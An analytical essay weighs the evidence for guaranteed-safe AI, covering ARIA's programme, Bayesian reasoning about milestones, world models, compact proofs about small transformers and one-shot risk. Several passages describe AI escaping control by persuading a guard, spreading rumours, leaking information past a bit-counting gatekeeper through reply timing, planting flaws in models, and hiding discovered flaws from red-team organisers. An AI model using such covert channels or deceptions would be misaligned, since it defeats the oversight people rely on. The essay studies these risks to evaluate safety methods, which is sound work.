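ARIA seems to have been right to stop the machine-learning grant before committing £18 million to abilities that commercial models were about to acquire. Much of the forecast behind the decision has held up. If ARIA had insisted on its original milestone, it would probably have spent two years training a model that was out of date by the time it was finished.

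ARIA's reasons for dropping the second application phase were about the pace of AI and the politics of deployment, and it did not say that the first-phase teams had found the idea unworkable. The demonstrations planned for that phase were the part of the programme closest to its original claim, because a controller on a real grid or supply chain has to cope with the model gap. Verified security software also has a model gap, in the hardware beneath it, but engineers designed and documented that hardware, whereas no comparable documentation exists for something like the demand for insulin.

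The cancellation may be slight evidence against guaranteed-safe AI, since a spectacular first phase would have been harder to abandon, but it doesn't count as a failed test. Suppose an observer gives the approach a 10% chance of working, and thinks ARIA would have cancelled with 70% probability if it works and 80% if it doesn't. The cancellation then lowers the observer's estimate to about 8.9%. A programme that moves to where results come fastest will collect more successes, but these will give supporters little evidence about the harder cases it left behind.

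ARIA could have funded both cybersecurity projects and a physical one. The eight cybersecurity projects cost £2.75 million each on average, and a physical project of that size would have taken less than 5% of the £59 million. The same red team could have attacked the physical project.

There may still be time for a small demonstration. Ammann's plan leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity call allowed about fifteen weeks from opening to the first day of work. On the same schedule, a call that opened in early January would give a team roughly eight months to work before the programme ends.

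## What does success in a bounded domain say about general AI?

A drone, a login program and a heated vessel are easy to test because engineers can list nearly everything that matters about them. Many supporters of guaranteed-safe AI hope the approach will also work for highly capable AI in open-ended human settings. A success with a drone is evidence for that hope only if the success would have been less likely had the approach been unable to work in those settings.

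### Two successes with different signals

Suppose an observer gives the approach a 5% chance of scaling to the general case. One team promises a verified compiler by next December. The observer gives this a 95% chance of success if the approach scales and 80% if it does not, since the team needs little more than AI that writes good proofs. Another team promises that an AI will manage medicine deliveries to a region's hospitals for a year, within proven safety limits. The AI must outperform the best system without such limits and withstand attackers who know how it works. The observer gives this a 50% chance of success if the approach scales and 5% if it does not.

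Bayes' rule then gives the signal of each result.

| Project | Chance of success if the approach scales | Chance of success if it does not | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | 95% | 80% | About 6% | About 1.3% |
| Hospital deliveries | 50% | 5% | About 34% | About 2.7% |

For the hospital project, the probability that the approach scales and the project succeeds is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. The probability that the approach does not scale but the project still succeeds is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Success would therefore raise the estimated probability that the approach scales from 5% to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0475), or about 34%. Failure would only halve the estimate, because the project would often fail even if the approach scales. For the compiler project, success would barely change the estimate, but failure would cut it to about a quarter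 of its starting value.

Nobody has measured these probabilities. A critic might think that a clever team had a 25% chance of succeeding at the hospital project even if the approach does not scale. For that critic, success would raise the estimated chance that the approach scales to only about 10%. It would help if both sides wrote down the first probability before anyone knew the result.

Several small successes can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because they may not be independent. Ten verified programs, for example, all depend on AI's ability to write proofs. Once one team has shown that AI can do this, the other nine successes are likely whether or not the approach scales, so the estimate rises only from 5% to about 6%. If the ten were independent pieces of evidence, each as informative as the compiler, the estimate would rise to about 23%.

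### What the general case needs

The general case has at least six requirements. AI must find the proofs. People must write specifications that express what they want, and world models that leave out nothing dangerous. The system must resist very capable adversaries, perform well enough to compete with AI that has no guarantee, and allow for how people behave. The table shows which requirements each kind of milestone tests.

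| Milestone | Proof search | Specifications | World models | Capable adversaries | Competitive performance | Human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about an existing program | Yes | Partly, since a standard or design often exists | Only of the computer | No | Partly, if the program must stay fast | No |
| Verified software under attack | Yes | Yes, for narrow properties | Only of the computer and network | Yes | Partly | No, if the rules exclude deceiving people |
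| Controller on a simulated grid | Yes | Yes | No, if the simulator is also the test | Only if someone attacks it | Yes | Only as total demand |
| Lock or drone that outsiders attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little | No |
| Hospital deliveries for a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A rough calculation shows why the least tested requirements matter most. If each of the six independently had a 60% chance of being achievable, the chance that all of them are would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Showing that one is achievable would raise this to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In general, showing that a requirement with probability p is achievable multiplies the total by 1/p. An observer who is already 95% sure about proof search would therefore raise a 5% overall estimate only to about 5.3% after complete success there. If the same observer gave human behaviour a 20% chance, a convincing success there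 would multiply the estimate by five.

Even for proofs, success on a small project may not carry over to a large one. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London describes using AI to write a sizeable proof in Lean without having used Lean before. This suggests a shortage of specialists is becoming less of an obstacle. But Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large projects in which proof length seemed to grow with the square of the length of the statement. A specification ten times as long might need a proof a hundred times as long.

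Donaldson gives another example from Amazon Web Services, where small, seemingly unrelated edits stopped verified code from passing its checks. Engineers on the company's verified authorization system reported that this brittleness worsened as the code grew and eventually delayed releases. A demonstration with a few hundred lines would probably not have revealed the problem.

### From software to physical systems

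Andrew Dickson's main objection, as Ammann summarises it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that physical processes are so much more complex than software that success in verifying software is only limited evidence that anyone can verify physical processes. This fairly describes most successes so far. The proof for xv6, for example, needed a model of a processor, which is much simpler than the weather or the human immune system.

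Ammann replies that a model often needs only the right level of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball. The researchers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players.

This example supports Ammann's claim that useful models can be simple, but it is weak evidence that such models can support guarantees. The robot could lose a few points to an unusual spin and still win the match. A safety proof would have to cover that spin, and Ammann acknowledges that the spring model has no certified limit on its error. Ammann would add a runtime monitor that switched to a backup controller when the ball deviated from its predicted path. As with the heated vessel, this helps only if the backup still has time to act.

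Dickson also argues that if people can't prove a DNA synthesis machine or a drone safe, they should expect even less from proofs against an AI that escapes human control. This doesn't quite follow, because the difficulty of a proof depends on how much of the world it has to describe. Engineers need a model of a computer to prove that a program can't write outside its sandbox, but they need a model of human biology to prove that a new virus is harmless, even though a virus may seem a simpler threat than a rogue AI. Dickson's argument is stronger for an AI that escapes by persuading someone to let it out, since the proof would then have to describe people.

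Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why. Omohundro answers that engineers in every field already rely on simplified models. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips will behave.

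Chip design is an unusually favourable case, because factories make the same structures billions of times and can measure how often those structures fail. A hospital has no such record for an event that has never happened. A written model still has an advantage over an informal list of dangers, because anyone can check its assumptions. If the model assumes that a delivery never takes more than two days, for example, anyone can look for one that took three.

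### Many narrow domains

Ammann responds to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about closed domains by arguing that the workflow for producing applications is general, even if each application is narrow. Engineers who have verified a controller for a heated vessel could use the same modelling language, proof tools and equations for a brewery.

Some evidence supports such savings. The seL4 team expected a second, similar kernel to take less than a third of the effort of the first. Ammann also points out that a world model and a specification can outlast any particular AI. A brewery that replaced its AI every year could keep both, so each AI would need less safety work.

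The engineers would still have to find out what can go wrong at each new site. Fermenting beer gives off carbon dioxide, which can suffocate workers in a cellar, and the engineers couldn't learn this from the equations for a heated vessel.

Separate guarantees must also be compatible. Suppose a verified grid controller may cut power to any district for up to an hour, while a verified water controller assumes that its pumps always have power. Both proofs are valid, but the district can still lose its water. With 100 such applications, there are 4,950 pairs to check, in addition to interactions among three or more. Ammann's workflow could therefore produce many useful systems without guaranteeing the safety of a society in which AI runs all of them together.

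Writing models and specifications is the slow part of the workflow. Dickson grants that AI helps with proofs, but doubts it will help enough with modelling before it becomes too dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, collect hypotheses from scientific papers, and show engineers the most surprising things their specification allows. For the vessel, an assistant might point out that the specification allows the temperature to stay at 79 °C for a month. Ammann would not let AI write whole models unsupervised, because a misaligned AI could build in a flaw and exploit it later.

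The evidence since then is mixed. The xv6 agents were much better at proofs than at choosing concepts, and specifications written by AI often had gaps. To test Ammann's claim directly, a team would have to freeze its tools and then work on three systems it had never seen, such as a greenhouse, a lift and a fish farm. If the team produced guarantees for all three within a month, and those guarantees held up under measurement and attack, this would be much better evidence for a general workflow than another success with the same drone.

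### Modelling people

Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out. Suppose each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of running a heater at six o'clock. Between 99,000 and 101,000 heaters will almost always be running, so a grid model can use that range without including the behavior of each household.

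A model of average household behaviour fails if households act together. A rumour that power will be free at six could lead people to turn on several hundred thousand heaters at once. An AI that can communicate with the public could start such a rumour, so a model that is sound for an ordinary grid controller may be unsound for a more capable system.

A reader of Ammann's essay asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. This is hard because the same words can be harmless or manipulative. "Your symptoms could be serious, so go to the hospital now" is good advice for someone having a heart attack, but it is manipulation if an AI says it to get a healthy security guard to leave the building. To distinguish the two cases, a gatekeeper would need a model of the guard, the building and the AI's reasons, as well as the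 sentence itself.

Another reader suggested limiting how much the AI can communicate. The specification would include the assumption that messages shorter than N bits can't harm people. Ammann's rule requiring a unique answer would limit each use of the AI to one bit, and people would stop using it before the Nth use. A gatekeeper could enforce this limit just by counting. But nobody knows a safe value for N, and 100 one-bit answers could spell a 20-letter message at five bits per letter. The AI could also leak information through timing. If people could distinguish 16 different delays before each reply, every reply would carry four extra bits. A limit this strict would also rule out ordinary conversation, where the problem arose.

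Wei Dai raised a related doubt in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*. Omohundro had suggested formalising mechanisms such as voting and prediction markets, so that people could be sure the technology carried out their rules. Dai objected that this would not address dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons. Omohundro replied that the ambition was low only for an initial stage, which more advanced solutions would need as a foundation.

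A verified voting machine would count votes correctly even if an AI had deceived half the voters, and a society that wanted trustworthy elections would still need the machine. But building a component like this is only weak evidence that people can build everything planned to rely on it. Similarly, the attacks in ARIA's cybersecurity projects don't include deceiving employees, so success in those projects will not show whether anyone can model manipulation.

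### Proofs about the network itself

If people can't specify which outputs are safe, they might try to prove something about the AI model that produces them. Hatfield-Dodds considers this hopeless for large models. In his talk, he says that even a model with a few billion weights, which he calls very small, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The collision-avoidance networks that researchers use as a standard test have 300 neurons each. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes the opacity of language models as a fundamental problem for certifying them.

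One difficulty is that errors in the bounds accumulate. In Omohundro's x − x example, a single subtraction turned an answer that is always 0 into a range from −1 to 1. A large network combines related numbers billions of times. If each layer doubled the width of the interval, 50 layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁵, and the final bound would be too wide to rule anything out. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* reported very large growth of this kind even for tiny models on toy tasks.

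Rounding also makes proofs harder. In a common computer format for decimal numbers, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away, while subtracting first gives 1. Systems that run large models don't always add numbers in the same order, so the same model can give slightly different results. The commenter thought that an adversary who controlled the order could influence a model dangerously. It is reasonable to assume that nobody does this in practice, but a proof that covers every case has to include the worst order.

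Proofs about a neural network can be much shorter if researchers understand how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had a single layer and had learned to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time.

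The researchers could prove this figure by running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This method is impossible for a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, because the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits.

They therefore studied what the small networks had learned. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies what it attends to. Given 40 and 41, for example, it usually outputs 41. This explanation lets a proof cover many inputs at once.

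| How the proof works | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyses the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees became weaker even though the networks were equally accurate in all three cases. Some other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero. Gross and colleagues attribute much of this weakening to small irregularities in the networks that their explanation does not cover. Suppose these irregularities produce 100 errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the errors are random, their sum will typically be about 1 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless someone can show that they partly cancel out. Larger networks have many more places for such errors to combine.

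Even the 95.3% is only a bound on average accuracy over random inputs. It allows failures on up to 4.7% of them, and an adversary could look for those, so it is much weaker than a guarantee that a model will never help someone make a weapon.

Compact proofs may be more useful as a measure of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to compare explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Researchers can use this as a feedback loop, changing an explanation to see whether the bound tightens or the proof gets shorter.

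Ammann and Omohundro reply that the gatekeeper design does not need proofs about large networks, since it checks only their outputs. This answers the objection wherever people can specify which outputs are safe, so the weak results for large networks are almost no evidence against a gatekeeper on a grid.

The reply doesn't help with conversation, teaching and other tasks for which nobody can write such a specification. The main alternative for these tasks would have been a proof about the network, and neither method is ready. As a possible compromise, the position paper on guaranteed-safe AI mentions extracting a readable decision rule from a trained network and using the rule instead. Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some dangerous uses will remain outside any such scheme. A milestone that compared explicit software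 with machine learning on a valuable open-ended task would show how much remains outside.

### When a serious failure is final

A feedback loop needs failures that people survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argues in the May 2026 post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that researchers can learn only from AI too weak to destroy humanity, but that their conclusions must hold for AI strong enough to do so. If the first attempt with such an AI goes badly wrong, researchers cannot try again.

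The loss of the Mars Observer illustrates the problem. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft in 1993, after 11 months in space and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The leading explanation is that fuel vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics and could test parts on Earth, but no test had reproduced 11 months of leakage without gravity.

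Engineers could correct mistakes on the Viking 1 lander, by contrast, by sending it new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

Unlike a space probe, an AI may behave well until misbehaviour would succeed. As Yudkowsky puts it, lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion. He does not recommend proof as the solution, and says that mathematics can't prove an AI safe, even in principle.

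Some replies dispute how much this argument establishes. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, thinks work with weaker AI can substantially change the chance of catastrophe. He sees the disagreement as being about how much of that work carries over, which the post does not settle. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a "first try" is a matter of degree. Sending new astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have returned safely is barely a first try, while the first rocket to leave the atmosphere clearly was one. Realistic tests can make the decisive attempt less new, and extra safeguards can make failure less disastrous.

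Kokotajlo still expects several decisive attempts, as each generation of AI helps build the next. If two independent attempts each have a one-third chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 56%.

Gradual testing helps only if there is reason to expect the earlier results to carry over. One commenter compares AI to a nuclear weapon that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing weapons with a tenth and then a fifth of the power doesn't show that the full test is safe if ignition happens only above some threshold.

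A proof can supply such a reason for part of the system. The proof for the heated vessel covers every possible sequence of commands, so it holds regardless of how capable the controller is. Engineers therefore don't have to predict the AI's behaviour from that of a weaker one, but they still rely on assumptions about the disturbances, the hardware and the ways the AI can affect the vessel. A more capable AI is more likely to find an exception to these assumptions. Another commenter compares this to cryptography, where a mathematical proof provides much of the assurance but people must still make sure that its assumptions hold.

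Researchers can test many of these assumptions while failure does little harm. They could have increasingly capable AI attack a small vessel or drone, including its gatekeeper, monitor and backup controller. Viking 1 shows why these attacks matter, because if an accepted command could overwrite the gatekeeper, no later guarantee would hold. An AI attacker might also hide a flaw it found. Organisers could check for this by planting a few flaws and seeing whether the AI reported them, although it might recognise the planted ones.

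No test available today can include an AI attacker more capable than any that exists. If a provable-safety approach would fail only against such an attacker, it would pass every current test with the same probability as an approach that never fails. By Bayes' rule, no number of these successes could help anyone tell the two approaches apart.

### Benefits that need no transfer

Securing infrastructure is worthwhile even if the approach never scales to general AI. If a verified firewall costs £3 million and prevents £10 million of damage, it is a good investment whatever the chance of scaling. Ammann argues that securing all critical software would be a major achievement by itself, and ARIA has since moved its applied work towards cybersecurity.

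One commenter on Ammann's essay agreed that better software security would be great, but said that "it's not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that AI companies could not yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. Even if a company handles its own model carefully, a thief could run a copy without safeguards. The reply is persuasive, because verified software could make theft harder without anyone having to specify what safe AI behaviour is.

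An attacker needs only one way in, so verifying 90% of the programs on a network may stop far fewer than 90% of attacks. Ammann wants guaranteed-safe AI to be part of a portfolio of methods, which is a good reason to combine it with monitoring. If proofs stopped 90% of attacks and an independent monitor blocked 90% of the rest, 1% would succeed. More would succeed if the same faulty hardware could disable both defenses.

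Verified systems could also help rivals cooperate. Ammann suggests that one party could prove to another that a data centre had used no more than an agreed amount of computing to train a model, without revealing the model. This would require hardware that neither party could secretly alter, but not a theory of human values or a model of society.

One of the harder benefits to obtain on Ammann's list is a "civilisational immune system" against engineered viruses. Researchers would identify DNA sequences whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, and find an antibody against each protein. DNA synthesis machines would not make any dangerous sequence for which no antibody had been found. Ammann accepts that this is beyond current abilities. Unlike a firewall, it depends on success in software carrying over to biology. If researchers could not model cells well enough, they would lose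 the benefit as well as the evidence.
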